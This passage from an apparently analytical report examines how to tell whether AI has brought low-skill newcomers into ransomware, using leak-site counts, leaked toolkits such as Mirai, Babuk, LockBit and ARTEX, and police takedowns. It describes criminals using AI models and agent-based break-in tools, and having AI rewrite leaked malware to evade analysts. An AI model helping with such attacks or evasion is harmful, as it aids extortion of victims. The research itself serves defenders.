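Treating the two recent groups as six-month survivors would give 50%, and leaving them out altogether would give 37.5%.

Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* (2026), part of the cyber-risk rating company's yearly ransomware report, compares new groups over equal periods of observation. Groups that first appeared between April and September 2025 lasted a median of 4.9 months, compared with 12.8 months for those that first appeared in the same months of 2024. The skill-threshold model predicts shorter survival among newcomers, but rebranding also shortens measured survival because a rebrand looks like one group leaving and another entering.

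Counting ransomware strains can greatly overstate entry. *Unveiling Dynamics and Patterns* (2024) repeats an estimate that more than 10,000 strains were active in the first half of 2022 and lasted 70 days on average, while a small number of people dominated the business. Anyone counting strains would have found an apparent boom in short-lived newcomers several months before ChatGPT came out.

### Specialisation

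Specialisation has no standard measure, and no public dataset lists who did each part of each attack. Four partial measures are workable.

**Roles per group.** Researchers can count how many jobs each person in a group does only if the group's internal messages leak. In a six-step attack, specialisation ranges from none, if one person does every step, to complete, if six people do one each. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026) reports that studies of the leaked Conti chats found defined leadership roles and specialised tasks, much as in a legitimate company. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) describes The Gentlemen, whose chats also leaked, as a top-three operation run by about nine people with AI-assisted tools and a wider network of affiliates.

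Comparing Conti's payroll with The Gentlemen's nine core staff does not show that AI has made gangs smaller, because Conti employed most of its attackers, while The Gentlemen relies on affiliates. Pooling messages from a long period causes another error, because someone who moved from one job to another will seem to have done both at once.

**Share of steps bought in.** For each attack, this is

B = steps done by outside suppliers / all steps

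A Qilin affiliate breaks in and steals the data, while Qilin provides the ransomware and the leak site and handles negotiation. If we divide an attack into seven steps (access, taking over the network, stealing data, encryption, publication, negotiation, laundering), an affiliate who also buys access and laundering gets five of the seven from others, so B is 5/7, or 0.71. An affiliate who used an AI model to write the ransomware and negotiate would reduce B to 3/7, or 0.43. The choice of steps is a judgement, and a longer list would give a different B.

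The steps can also be weighted by cost. An affiliate who pays Qilin 20% of the ransom and a broker a sixth of it, the share Volkov received, spends about 37% of the ransom on suppliers. A step that AI makes trivial might be one of seven steps but account for almost none of the cost.

**Access-broker listings.** Brokers advertise on forums, so researchers can track the number of new adverts each month, the number of sellers and the asking prices. A fall in listings per victim might mean that attackers now break in themselves, but it might equally mean that brokers have moved to private chats or that a few gangs have their own stocks of access, as The Gentlemen did. A newly discovered flaw in a popular device would push listings up even if criminals divided the work as before. Incident responders can check these explanations by finding out, in each case, whether the attacker bought the login.

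**Job adverts and product ranges.** Job adverts show which roles criminals want to fill and how much experience they ask for. The Gentlemen's operators advertise on several forums for penetration testers, people who are paid to break into networks legally. If AI lowered the skill required, operators might start to accept applicants with less experience. The number of product categories each seller offers is a measure of specialisation. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016), a study of forums for trading stolen cards, cites research by Holt in which two-thirds of sellers sold only one category of product.

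Adverts can badly understate specialisation. *Entanglement* (2022) describes two studies that looked for "as-a-service" adverts, one on eight anonymous markets over six years and the other on HackForums over eleven years. Both found few, despite clear evidence from other research that cybercriminals specialise. Some recruiting happens outside criminal forums, because much of the work is ordinary IT and a freelancer may not know its purpose.

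Measured specialisation also depends on the choice of forum. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines the trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software, on exploit.in, a mainly Russian-speaking forum with restricted access. The forum's rules let buyers and sellers trust each other without having met, so a crypter developer need not know anyone who spreads malware. HackForums is English-speaking and has historically had no entry fee, and its crypter market appears less specialised. A dataset that gained exploit.in and lost HackForums halfway through would show specialisation rising even if neither forum had changed.

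### Why one market can have 127, 71 or 17 groups

Three counts of active groups from early 2026 differ widely but may all be correct. Black Kite counted 127 at the end of March, and Check Point counted 71 for the first quarter. Arete, which helps victims respond to attacks, encountered 17 in January, according to its *Ransomware Trends & Data Insights* (2026).

Black Kite counts a group as active if it posted at least one victim in the previous 12 months. Its window opened on April 1, 2025, so it includes groups that posted in the spring and were gone by the autumn. Check Point uses a three-month window. The length of the window affects the count even within one dataset. Rapid7's *The 2024 Ransomware Landscape* (2025) counted 75 groups active over the whole of 2024, but only 45 in an average month.

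The trackers also cover different sites, but that explains less of the gap. For the second quarter of 2026, Check Point first reported 93 groups and later 91. GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights Q2 2026* (2026) also reported 91, and CyberMaxx's *Q2 2026 Ransomware Research Report* (2026) reported 106. The highest of these counts is 16% above the lowest, whereas Black Kite's 127 is 79% above Check Point's 71.

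Arete's count of 17 differs because it includes only groups that attacked its own clients. Such counts depend on how many cases a firm handles. With twice as many cases, Arete would see more groups even if the market had not changed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that S-RM, a security consultancy, handled more than 800 incidents in 2025 and encountered 67 ransomware groups, up from 58 the year before. Without the number of ransomware cases in each year, nobody can tell how much of that rise reflects a change in the market.

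| Who counted | Source | Period | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Kite | Leak sites | April 2025 to March 2026 | 127 |
| Rapid7 | Leak sites | 2024 | 75 |
| Check Point Research | Leak sites | January to March 2026 | 71 |
| S-RM, via DLA Piper | Its own cases | 2025 | 67 |
| Rapid7 | Leak sites | Average month of 2024 | 45 |
| Arete | Its own cases | January 2026 | 17 |

Casework and leak sites can also give different pictures of concentration. Akira accounted for 17% of Arete's cases in January 2026, but only about 10% of leak-site victims that quarter. Akira and Qilin together made up almost half of S-RM's ransomware cases in 2025. Client lists may explain part of the difference, since more than 60% of S-RM's incidents involved American companies. Shares also swing widely in small samples. The three most active groups had 57% of Arete's cases in December 2025 and 34% a month later.

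### How leak sites mislead

Müller and Yannikos (2026) explain in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* that criminals run leak sites to pressure victims. The criminals have no reason to keep complete or honest records there.

Curated Intel's *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022) warns analysts that the sites mainly list organisations that did not pay. If A is the number of attacks and p the share of victims who pay before the group names them, then

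posted victims = A × (1 − p)

Check Point puts the ransom payment rate at about 23% in 2026, down from 85% in 2019. If groups posted every victim who didn't pay and no one else, 1,000 attacks would produce 150 leak-site posts at the old rate and 770 at the new one, a fivefold rise with no increase in attacks. The real effect is smaller, because groups name some victims first and remove them once they pay. Payment rates are also uncertain. Among S-RM's clients, the rate rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025.

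Leaving out victims who pay also distorts measures of concentration. Suppose an established gang and a newcomer each attack 100 companies. Forty victims pay the gang, whose decryption tool has a good reputation, and ten pay the newcomer. The gang then lists 60 victims on its leak site and the newcomer lists 90, so the newcomer looks 50% larger. This might be one reason Akira's share is larger in casework than on leak sites.

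Some posted victims are invented. A group called 0APT appeared in late January 2026 and named more than 200 victims within about a week. GuidePoint Security found that some were made-up company names and the rest were real organisations that nobody had breached. A rival group, KryBit, later broke into 0APT's servers and published logs confirming that 0APT had fabricated all of its 190 or more initial victims, according to Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026). 0APT would have ranked third for the quarter if Check Point had counted these victims. Check Point ranked The Gentlemen third with 166, so it must have left out most of 0APT's. GuidePoint found some other sources still describing 0APT as a sophisticated new group more than a week later.

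Invented victims affect the search for low-skill entrants more than the total. Someone who can't break into companies but wants to look like a ransomware group has a reason to invent victims. The 0APT site asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and in 2024 the people behind a fake group called Mogilevich claimed to have cheated other criminals out of at least $85,000. So a count of small new names will include some fraudsters who never attacked a company.

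Posting dates can mislead in the same way. In July 2026 DeadLock published most of its victims in a single batch, apparently older cases it had never listed. LockBit named 85 victims in January 2026 and 33 in February. Check Point thought the January figure probably reflected access the group had built up before its relaunch, and said some of the posts might be recycled or fictional.

A single campaign can also change concentration measures substantially. In the first quarter of 2025, Cl0p posted about 390 victims in one burst after exploiting a flaw in Cleo's file-transfer software. Those victims made up 17% of the quarter's total and alone added about 290 points to the HHI. Check Point reported a top-10 share of 71% for that quarter, but without Cl0p the other nine groups had about 65% of the remaining victims. The 2026 report describes its own 71.1% as the highest concentration since early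 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Check Point's 71% for the first quarter of 2025. Researchers should calculate every measure with and without such campaigns.

### Other records, and who could spot a beginner

A low-skill entrant appears on a leak site only after setting one up and naming a victim. Even then, the post contains little evidence of how skilled the entrant is. Other records cover some of the people that leak sites miss.

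Bitcoin payments are public, so researchers who know which addresses belong to criminals can add up what each group earned and calculate the top-10 share or HHI by revenue. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) identified more than $700 million in likely ransomware payments this way, and its totals were broadly in line with those in companies' private data. But *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), which used the largest public collection of ransom addresses at the time, warned that the collection might overrepresent some families, such as NetWalker, whose records were more complete. An HHI calculated from it would partly reflect which families' addresses had become public.

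Ransom payments are easier to recognise when they follow a fixed pattern. According to *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023), the DeadBolt gang asked owners of network storage devices for a fixed 0.03 bitcoin, about $1,100 at the time, and automatically published each decryption key on the blockchain once the victim had paid. Most beginners' payments will be harder to identify. A beginner who never receives a ransom leaves no payment to trace, and one who does remains an anonymous address until a victim or the police report it. Payment records still help remove false entrants, because similar payment patterns in two supposedly separate ransomware families can point to a rebrand.

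Incident responders have the best view of attackers' skill because they examine the victim's network and can see which tools the attacker used and what went wrong. S-RM's cases included BlackCard, a group that accidentally wiped servers while copying data from them, and other inexperienced groups that set unrealistic deadlines or published data too early. A list of victims would not make these mistakes clear. But beginners are likely to attack small businesses, which are the least likely to hire a response firm, so responders probably see only the beginners who happened to attack a larger company.

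Reporting a crime to the police costs nothing, but many victims don't do it. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, worked out how many attacks Dutch businesses suffered between 2019 and 2023 by comparing police reports, responders' cases and leak sites. Their method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. In its simplest form, with a attacks on one list, b on another and m on both,

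N = a × b / m

If the police know of 100 attacks, responders know of 80, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400 (100 × 80 ÷ 20). This formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Victims who pay a ransom break that assumption, since they may hire a responder but rarely appear on a leak site. The overlap between responders' lists and leak sites is then too small, and the estimate too high. With three lists, researchers can allow for some of the connections between them.

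Meurs and colleagues found that only about 40% of attacks on large and medium-sized companies reached the police. They judged their estimate for small companies too high to be reliable. This is a serious gap for research on beginners, whose victims are most likely to be small companies. In Britain, companies also report ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator, which publishes the figures. Few people seem to know these figures exist, according to RUSI's *Ransomware attacks hit record level in UK, according to neglected official data*. Police and regulator reports count attacks, and victims often can't say who attacked them or how experienced the attacker was.

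Leaked databases are one of the few ways to find beginners who work under an established name. *Inside LockBit* (2025), for example, analyses the group's internal records, which contain information about the people behind the brand that a leak site conceals. Such leaks are rare and usually come from the largest groups, which have the least need for beginners.

Among these sources, only forums can include beginners who haven't yet committed a crime. Someone asking which chatbot will write malware, or complaining that the code it produced doesn't work, leaves a dated record of what they could and couldn't do. Open forums such as HackForums are the best place to look, since exploit.in restricts who can join. But one person can hold several accounts, and many who ask how to commit a crime never try.

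## Telling AI uplift from leaked toolkits

A leaked toolkit is criminal source code or a ransomware builder that has become public, so anyone can reuse it for free. Like AI, it gives people an ability they lacked, and in the threshold model a leak and an AI model of equal strength bring in the same number of newcomers. Leaks are therefore the closest alternative explanation for a rise in new groups. They are also a useful baseline, because an AI model that brings in no more people than a free builder did may have added little to what criminals already had.

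### What followed each leak

The best-measured leak was of the malware Mirai, which is used for a different crime from ransomware. Mirai takes over poorly secured cameras, routers and video recorders and joins them into a botnet, a network of infected devices that criminals use to knock websites offline with floods of traffic. It appeared in August 2016, and its source code was public on HackForums from September 30.

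In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the effects of the release until the end of February 2017. They analysed about 1,000 samples of the malware, traced its control servers, and found 33 clusters of servers that shared no infrastructure. That suggests many separate operators, though they could not tie each cluster to a different person. By mid-October 2016, newer botnets had overtaken the original. On October 21, three weeks after the release, one of them attacked the internet company Dyn and disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other large sites.

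Most of the new botnets stayed small. Infected devices look up the address of their control server, so the number of lookups roughly indicates a botnet's size. At one large American internet provider, the three biggest clusters each peaked at more than 36,000 lookups a day, while the fourth peaked at under 10,000. Improving the code did not guarantee success. One operator kept adding new passwords for breaking into devices and still ranked 19th of 33, while the botnet that attacked Dyn ranked first with no sign of development in its software. If that is typical, AI that mainly helps criminals modify code may help them less than one would expect.

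Attackers kept reusing Mirai's code long after the original botnet had faded. By May 2018, Liu and Wang had collected more than 32,000 samples, covering dozens of variants and over 1,000 control servers (*Tracking Mirai variants*, 2018). *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) reviewed Mirai's descendants nine years after the code's release.

In June 2021 someone leaked the builder for Babuk, a Russian ransomware family. A builder is a tool that lets its user produce customised ransomware without programming. Security Affairs, a security news site, reported that by June 29 an attacker was using it against victims around the world and demanding 0.006 bitcoin, about $210. The original gang had demanded hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Babuk's source code also leaked that September.

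SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* examines reuse of the leaked code in ransomware for ESXi, a VMware product that runs many virtual servers on one machine. SentinelLABS found ten families related to the code. There was little sign of reuse until early 2022. The ESXi variants emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023, and ChatGPT came out during that period. The leak is a much better explanation for these ten families than AI, though a count of new families alone would have given good reason to suspect AI.

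Not all the ransomware built on Babuk's leaked code came from beginners. Play, an established gang, used it for its first known Linux version. Conti's leaked chats show that the gang had struggled to get its own ESXi program working. A version of that program appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and SentinelLABS thinks Conti may have borrowed from Babuk to finish it.

Conti's code leaked in 2022. Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research arm, lists it among the leaks that let unskilled people make ransomware, but doesn't count the groups that reused it. Talos has more detail on Chaos, a cruder ransomware builder that leaked in April 2022. A renamed version, Yashma, appeared the next month, and a surge of new strains followed in 2023. People using strains made from leaked code demanded $3.50 to $4,390, while the best-known gangs demanded millions. Talos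 suggests that those making the smaller demands may have been working alone or new to the business.

The builder for LockBit 3.0 became public in September 2022. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* reports that the security company's responders found it in use immediately afterwards, in an attack by a previously unknown group calling itself National Hazard Agency. Kaspersky later analysed 396 LockBit samples. Of these, 312 came from the leaked builders, according to The Hacker News' *LockBit 3.0 Ransomware Builder* (2023). In 77 samples, the ransom note never mentioned LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. Outsiders probably made more than 77, since an impostor gains from leaving a feared name in the note.

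The number of ransomware samples or families is not the number of groups, because one group can use several. Kaspersky's *How “professional” ransomware variants boost cybercrime groups* describes Key Group, which used eight ransomware families in a little over two years. Another group, SEXi, used Babuk's code against Linux systems and LockBit's against Windows. Counting each family as a separate group would give ten groups instead of two.

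In May 2025 VanHelsing, a two-month-old ransomware service, published its own code after a former developer tried to sell it. The release included the affiliate portal, the leak site and the Windows builder (Dissent, 2025, *VanHelsing ransomware builder leaked on hacking forum*), so it contained much of what an operator needs to start. But the product was hardly proven, as VanHelsing had eight known victims at the time (Techzine, *VanHelsing ransomware source code leaked on hacker forum*).

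The older leaks are still more prominent than the newer one. DataBreach.com's *RansomWho?* (2026) describes Global Secret Group, which started in June 2026 using LockBit 3.0 code that had been public for almost four years. A month later it was among the most active groups in Arete's casework.

The latest toolkit to spread this way is ARTEX, an open-source program from China in which AI agents carry out several stages of a break-in. Criminals have used it since at least August 2026, according to an FBI notice described in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026). Its author withdrew it on October 8, but copies and a paid edition stayed in use, and one copy contained a backdoor, according to *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026). For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were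 distributing it to anyone who wanted it.

| Toolkit | Became public | First known reuse | Measured reuse | Late example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | September 2016 | Within three weeks | 33 separate server clusters in five months | Variants still under study in 2025 |
| Babuk builder | June 2021 | Within days | No count | No date |
| Babuk source code | September 2021 | Little before mid-2022 | 10 ESXi families by mid-2023 | SEXi, 2024 |
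| Conti | 2022 | No date | No count | No date |
| Chaos builder | April 2022 | May 2022 | Surge of strains in 2023 | 2023 |
| LockBit 3.0 builder | September 2022 | Almost at once | 312 of 396 samples | Global Secret Group, 2026 |
| VanHelsing | May 2025 | No date | No count | No date |
| ARTEX (contains AI) | 2026 | By August 2026 | Over 1,400 exposed copies online | November 2026 |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports 1,400 copies of ARTEX, at least a tenth of which were running alongside other malicious tools. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate security testers, so the figure is not a count of criminals.

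### What AI would have to add

Leaked builders don't help with the hard part of an attack, which is taking over a company's network. Kaspersky considers that step time-consuming, if not impractical, for a beginner. Many users of leaked code demanded tiny ransoms, which fits that view, since a beginner who can only infect home computers can't expect millions.

Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill criminals got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. AI would have to help with the break-in to give them more than leaked toolkits already have. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) argues that AI tools that help with break-ins lower the skill threshold, because they link scanning, testing for weaknesses and the steps that follow.

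The security blogger BushidoToken (2026) is more cautious in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, describing ARTEX and similar tools as strongest at finding a way into a corporate network and weak at working undetected once inside. Experienced affiliates can buy access from brokers, so they have good reason to ignore these tools, but that reason is less persuasive for a beginner who can't afford a broker. Price also matters, since two affiliates of established groups spent about $4,500 and $23,900 on AI models to run their attacks, while the LockBit builder was free.

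### Traces of a leak

Shared code is the most direct evidence that malware came from a leaked toolkit. SentinelLABS found suspected Babuk derivatives by searching for an ungrammatical phrase in Babuk's code, "Doesn't encrypted files". It then compared each one with a reference program compiled from Babuk's leaked source, looking for the same functions, file names and messages. Liu and Wang classified Mirai samples by their settings, control servers, attack methods and password lists, which separates variants better than the names their makers chose.

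Researchers can also put a number on the similarity. *MalTree* (2026), a project that builds family trees of malware automatically, checks its results with the Jaccard index. If one program has a set A of function names and another has a set B, then

J = names in both / names in either

Two programs with 100 names each and 80 in common have 120 different names between them, so J is 80/120, or 0.67. Mirai and its known variant Okiru score 0.82.

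Programs with a shared origin can have a low score. MooBot descends from Mirai and still contains function names specific to Mirai, but it scores low because its makers built the program differently. Even a high score doesn't show which program came first. *MalTree* lists Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai, with a score of 0.58, but Antonakakis and colleagues say Bashlite came earlier and Mirai developed from it.

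Two programs may also share code that neither took from a leak. Talos counted ESXiArgs, which hit many unpatched servers in February 2023, among Babuk's descendants. SentinelLABS compared the two and found that the only notable similarity was their use of the same publicly available encryption code. It also found overlaps between Babuk, Conti and REvil, and suggested that all three gangs may have hired the same developer.

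Botnets may change so much that their common origin stops mattering. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) spent more than eight months observing two botnets usually counted as Mirai's descendants and concluded that they had become distinct. Liu and Wang had already described one of them, Hajime, as merely borrowing ideas or code from Mirai.

AI weakens the code test most. A criminal can have an AI model rewrite leaked code until an analyst no longer recognises it, so that the group looks like a genuine newcomer with its own software. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, crediting the leak alone when a beginner could not have adapted the code without AI. Check Point Research found that Yurei, a ransomware group from 2025, used a program freely available on GitHub and changed little except how it handles several drives at once. A competent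 programmer or a chatbot could have made that change, and we can't tell which from the finished program.

Timing is a simpler test, because a leak has a specific date. New Mirai botnets appeared within weeks of the release, and Kaspersky found the LockBit builder in use almost at once. But Babuk's code took most of a year to reappear in ESXi ransomware, so a leak can cause a jump in new groups that nobody connects with it. Timing is harder to use for AI, because companies release new models so often that almost any jump will follow a release.

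Persistent entry by new attackers is weak evidence of AI uplift, because leaked tools can also keep attracting new users. Entry due to AI should last longer, since AI models keep improving while a leak's effects might fade as defenders learn to recognise the tool. Talos points out that leaked code helps defenders write detection rules. Mirai's infected devices fell from a peak of 600,000 in late November 2016 to about 100,000 three months later. The number at one Colombian internet provider fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that the company had acted. But Mirai's code was still reused after infections declined, and the LockBit builder was still attracting new users in 2026.

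The range of crimes affected may be more informative. Mirai's code mainly helped people flood websites with traffic, and a ransomware builder helps people commit extortion. A general-purpose chatbot should help with many crimes, so a simultaneous rise in several of them would be hard to attribute to one leak. Hughes and colleagues found AI's main effects in search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams, which a ransomware builder would not explain. But those businesses were already highly automated, so the effect need not have involved beginners. Several kinds of crime can also rise together for other reasons, such as a shortage of legal work, and an AI tool built for one purpose, such as ARTEX, may affect only one kind.

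### Judging whether AI wrote the code

Analysts often look first for stylistic signs of AI, such as comments that explain every trivial step, very regular formatting, leftover placeholder text, and references to functions that don't exist. Fluent English in the code is another clue if the author writes poor English elsewhere, as with FunkSec, a ransomware group that emerged in late 2024.

Compilers discard comments, so much of this evidence is missing from compiled programs. Style is therefore easiest to judge in scripts or in source code that criminals have exposed by mistake. Even in those, it proves little about the author, because tutorials and open-source projects are also full of tidy comments, and a criminal may have copied a passage that someone else produced with AI. Criminals can also delete the comments to hide their use of AI.

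The value of such a judgement also depends on how common AI-written malware is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals used AI to write 100 of 1,000 samples. A style check flags 70 of those 100 but also 90 of the other 900, so only 44% of the flagged samples really involve AI. If criminals had written 500 of the 1,000 with AI, the same check would flag 350 of them and 50 of the rest. Its positive results would then be correct 88% of the time, but it would miss 150 AI-written samples. If most programmers use AI, a positive result will usually be right, but it will be weak evidence of whether the author was a beginner.

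Records of someone using AI are much stronger evidence than the style of their code. In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen, two established ransomware groups. The servers held 8,257 AI chat messages and 46 ransomware builds (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*). The messages can also show what the affiliates asked for, which helps in judging their skill because beginners and experts ask different questions.

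However, exposed records come from careless people. BushidoToken notes that small new crews are visibly trying AI hacking tools, while most top affiliates appear not to be. According to the same article, criminals who run a model on their own computers leave almost no sign of it unless they make a security mistake. Beginners presumably make more of these mistakes. If so, the public record exaggerates the link between AI and low skill, because some of the visible gap in AI use between small crews and top affiliates comes from how well they hide it.

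### Recounting entry without the leaks

An analyst who wants to know whether AI has brought in new groups can remove the effect of leaks in four steps.

1. Collect a malware sample for each new group and compare it with every toolkit that was public before the group appeared.
2. Sort the groups into those that used leaked code with few changes, those that changed it heavily, those with no match, and those that left no sample. Put groups that relied on a toolkit containing AI, such as ARTEX, in a separate category, since removing them would remove the effect under study.
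3. Recalculate the entry rate without the groups that barely changed the leaked code. Treat the heavily changed and missing cases as uncertain and give a range.
4. Apply the same rules to a period before November 2022 and compare the two rates.

In the third quarter of 2026, 42 brands appeared for the first time against 91 existing ones, an entry rate of 46%. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of the 42 used leaked code almost unchanged, 3 had changed it heavily, 15 matched no leaked code and 12 left no sample. The entry rate without leaks would then be between 16% (15/91), counting only the brands that matched no leaked code, and 33% (30/91), excluding only those that used it almost unchanged. Classifying new brands this way is manageable, since Check Point Research counted just 45 new groups in the first nine months of 2025.

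Groups that steal data without encrypting anything often have no malware sample. ExfilSquad, which claimed a breach at Britain's Department for Education in July 2026, normally works this way. A leaked ransomware builder can't explain its entry into the market, but that isn't evidence that AI does.

The third step probably removes too much. It treats everyone who used leaked code as someone who would otherwise have stayed out, though some could have written their own ransomware or rented it. The analyst should therefore check whether the share of newcomers using leaked code has changed. If AI lets more beginners write their own software, that share should fall, provided analysts can still recognise leaked code after someone has rewritten it.

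Once analysts have also excluded veterans working under new names, they still need to check whether incident responders find that the remaining newcomers broke in themselves, without buying access, and whether any records show the newcomers relying on AI to break in.

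## Telling AI uplift from takedowns, group collapses and falling profits

Police operations can lead to new group names on leak sites without bringing anyone new into crime. When police shut down a large ransomware group, or its operators walk away, the affiliates scatter. For some months afterward, the data show more and smaller groups and a lower top-10 share, much as they might with AI uplift.

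### How a takedown changes the figures

In a hypothetical market, 40 groups have 1,000 victims a quarter, and each affiliate attacks ten companies. The largest group has 25 affiliates and therefore 250 victims. Nine other large groups have 50 victims each, and 30 small groups have 10 each.

Police shut down the leader but arrest none of its affiliates, who still know how to break into companies. In the next quarter, ten of the 25 start brands of their own, nine join the other large groups, one to each group, and six lie low. A quarter later the ten give up their brands, because running a leak site and negotiating with victims are extra work. They and the six who lay low all join the same surviving group.

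| Stage | Groups | Victims | Top-10 share | HHI | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takedown | 40 | 1,000 | 70% | 880 | 11 |
| One quarter after | 49 | 940 | 59% | 412 | 24 |
| Two quarters after | 39 | 1,000 | 71% | 802 | 12 |

The entry rate in the middle quarter is 25% (10/40), although no newcomer took up crime at any point.

Beginners who enter and soon fail would also make the number of groups rise and fall, so that pattern alone can't distinguish them from veterans regrouping. The total number of victims helps. When veterans regroup, their victims reappear under the larger groups' names, and the total ends up where it began. The total rises and then falls back if beginners fail, because no other group takes over their victims.

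### From LockBit to LockBit 5.0

In December 2023, police disrupted ALPHV, a large ransomware service also known as BlackCat. LockBit's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, invited ALPHV's affiliates to switch to LockBit. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* counted 20 new LockBit affiliate accounts that month, about twice the monthly average for the previous 18 months, when 173 were opened. Such moves add no new names to leak sites.

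LockBit was then the largest ransomware service, with 20% to 30% of all leak-site victims. On February 19, 2024, police took over its leak site in Operation Cronos, which involved agencies from 12 countries. They exposed its affiliates' account names and offered victims decryption keys. LockBitSupp opened a new site five days later. LockBit's revenue still fell by almost 80%, according to an estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, cited in *Inside LockBit*.

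The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports 194 affiliates before the operation and 69 afterwards. In a statement reported in ITPro's *LockBit mastermind unmasked by law enforcement*, the agency said that average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73% and that less sophisticated affiliates appeared to be behind the remaining attacks. LockBit hid much of this decline by filling its new leak site with old victims and with attacks that used other groups' ransomware.

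The agency's records also show how often affiliates failed. Of the 194, 148 built an attack and 119 negotiated with a victim. The other 75 never negotiated, and 39 of those who did apparently received nothing. Up to 114 affiliates, or 59%, therefore paid thousands of dollars or pounds to join and earned no ransom. Trend Micro noticed that some accounts looked like the operators' own tests, so the true share is probably a little lower. It is still a rough baseline for AI uplift, because ready-made ransomware from the market leader was not enough for most affiliates to earn a ransom.

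Operation Cronos also casts doubt on whether National Hazard Agency, which Kaspersky had found using the leaked LockBit builder, was a new group. Trend Micro reports that it was probably a major subgroup of LockBit, and suspected that its leader was Ivan Kondratyev, a well-known criminal whom prosecutors indicted during the operation. If so, the group consisted of insiders and is not evidence that the leak helped outsiders.

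In March 2024 ALPHV disappeared in an apparent exit scam, in which operators vanish with their affiliates' money. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* argues that affiliates of ALPHV and LockBit were bound to move to other programmes, since operators compete for affiliates as any service business competes for customers. RansomHub, one of the services that tried to attract LockBit's affiliates, itself closed in April 2025.

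The figures then moved much as in the invented market. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the top-10 share fell from 71%, a figure inflated by Cl0p's burst of victims, to 56%. The number of groups reached a record 85, of which 47 posted fewer than ten victims. Survivors grew at the same time. Check Point Research reports that Qilin, which recruited RansomHub's affiliates aggressively, went from 36 victims a month to 75, INC from 23 to 39, and Play from 28 to 33, a combined gain of 60 a month. The total number of victims hardly changed, from 1,607 in the second quarter to 1,592 in the third. Check Point attributes this to police mostly targeting operators and their servers, while the affiliates who carry out the attacks remain free.

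LockBit returned in September 2025 with version 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500, down from the thousands that earlier affiliates had paid. This cut had nothing to do with AI. An operator who has lost most of his affiliates has a motive to lower the price, and cheap access will attract beginners.

In the first quarter of 2026, LockBit had 163 victims, up from 79 the quarter before, and ranked fourth among ransomware groups. The ten largest groups' share of victims was back at 71%, and the number of groups had fallen to 71. American organisations, once more than half of LockBit's victims, were now about a fifth. Check Point Research suspects that LockBit is avoiding countries that pursue it, though its new affiliates may just live elsewhere. LockBit accounted for 31% of all listed victims in Brazil and 37% in Mexico, so someone comparing countries to find AI's effect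 could mistake LockBit's shift for that effect.

In the first quarter of 2024, Check Point counted 51 groups, and the top 10 had a 68% share. Two years later the top 10's share was similar, but there were 20 more groups. If takedowns alone had caused these changes, the number of groups should also have returned to its old level, so something else must account for the extra 20 or so.

### What police action did to DDoS-for-hire services

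Check Point inferred its explanation from the order of events and did not estimate what would have happened without the closures. Researchers have stronger evidence on DDoS-for-hire services, or booters. These websites charge from a few dollars a month to knock a victim offline with a flood of traffic, and their customers need almost no skill.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used an interrupted time series. They fitted a model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for school holidays, and measured how far the counts fell below the model around police actions. The counts came from decoy machines that attackers tried to use, and the researchers compared them with the running totals that booters display on their own sites. The model, a negative binomial regression, works with the logarithm of the expected count,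 so a coefficient b means a change of

eᵇ − 1

In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domain names. Attacks were about 32% below the expected number for ten weeks (the coefficient for the event is −0.393, and e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

The operation closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Some services appeared immediately afterwards and disappeared within weeks. More arrived after a month but added few attacks. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the same operation, describes a faster return. One seized booter had registered a spare domain six months earlier, and three days after the seizure that domain was among the million most visited sites. Customers' old passwords still worked, which suggests it was the same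 service, and a count of domain names would miss this.

Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual drops in the data and then matched them to events in the news, so they may have credited police with drops that were coincidental. The differences between countries make that less likely. After police seized Webstresser, then the biggest booter, in April 2018, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation.

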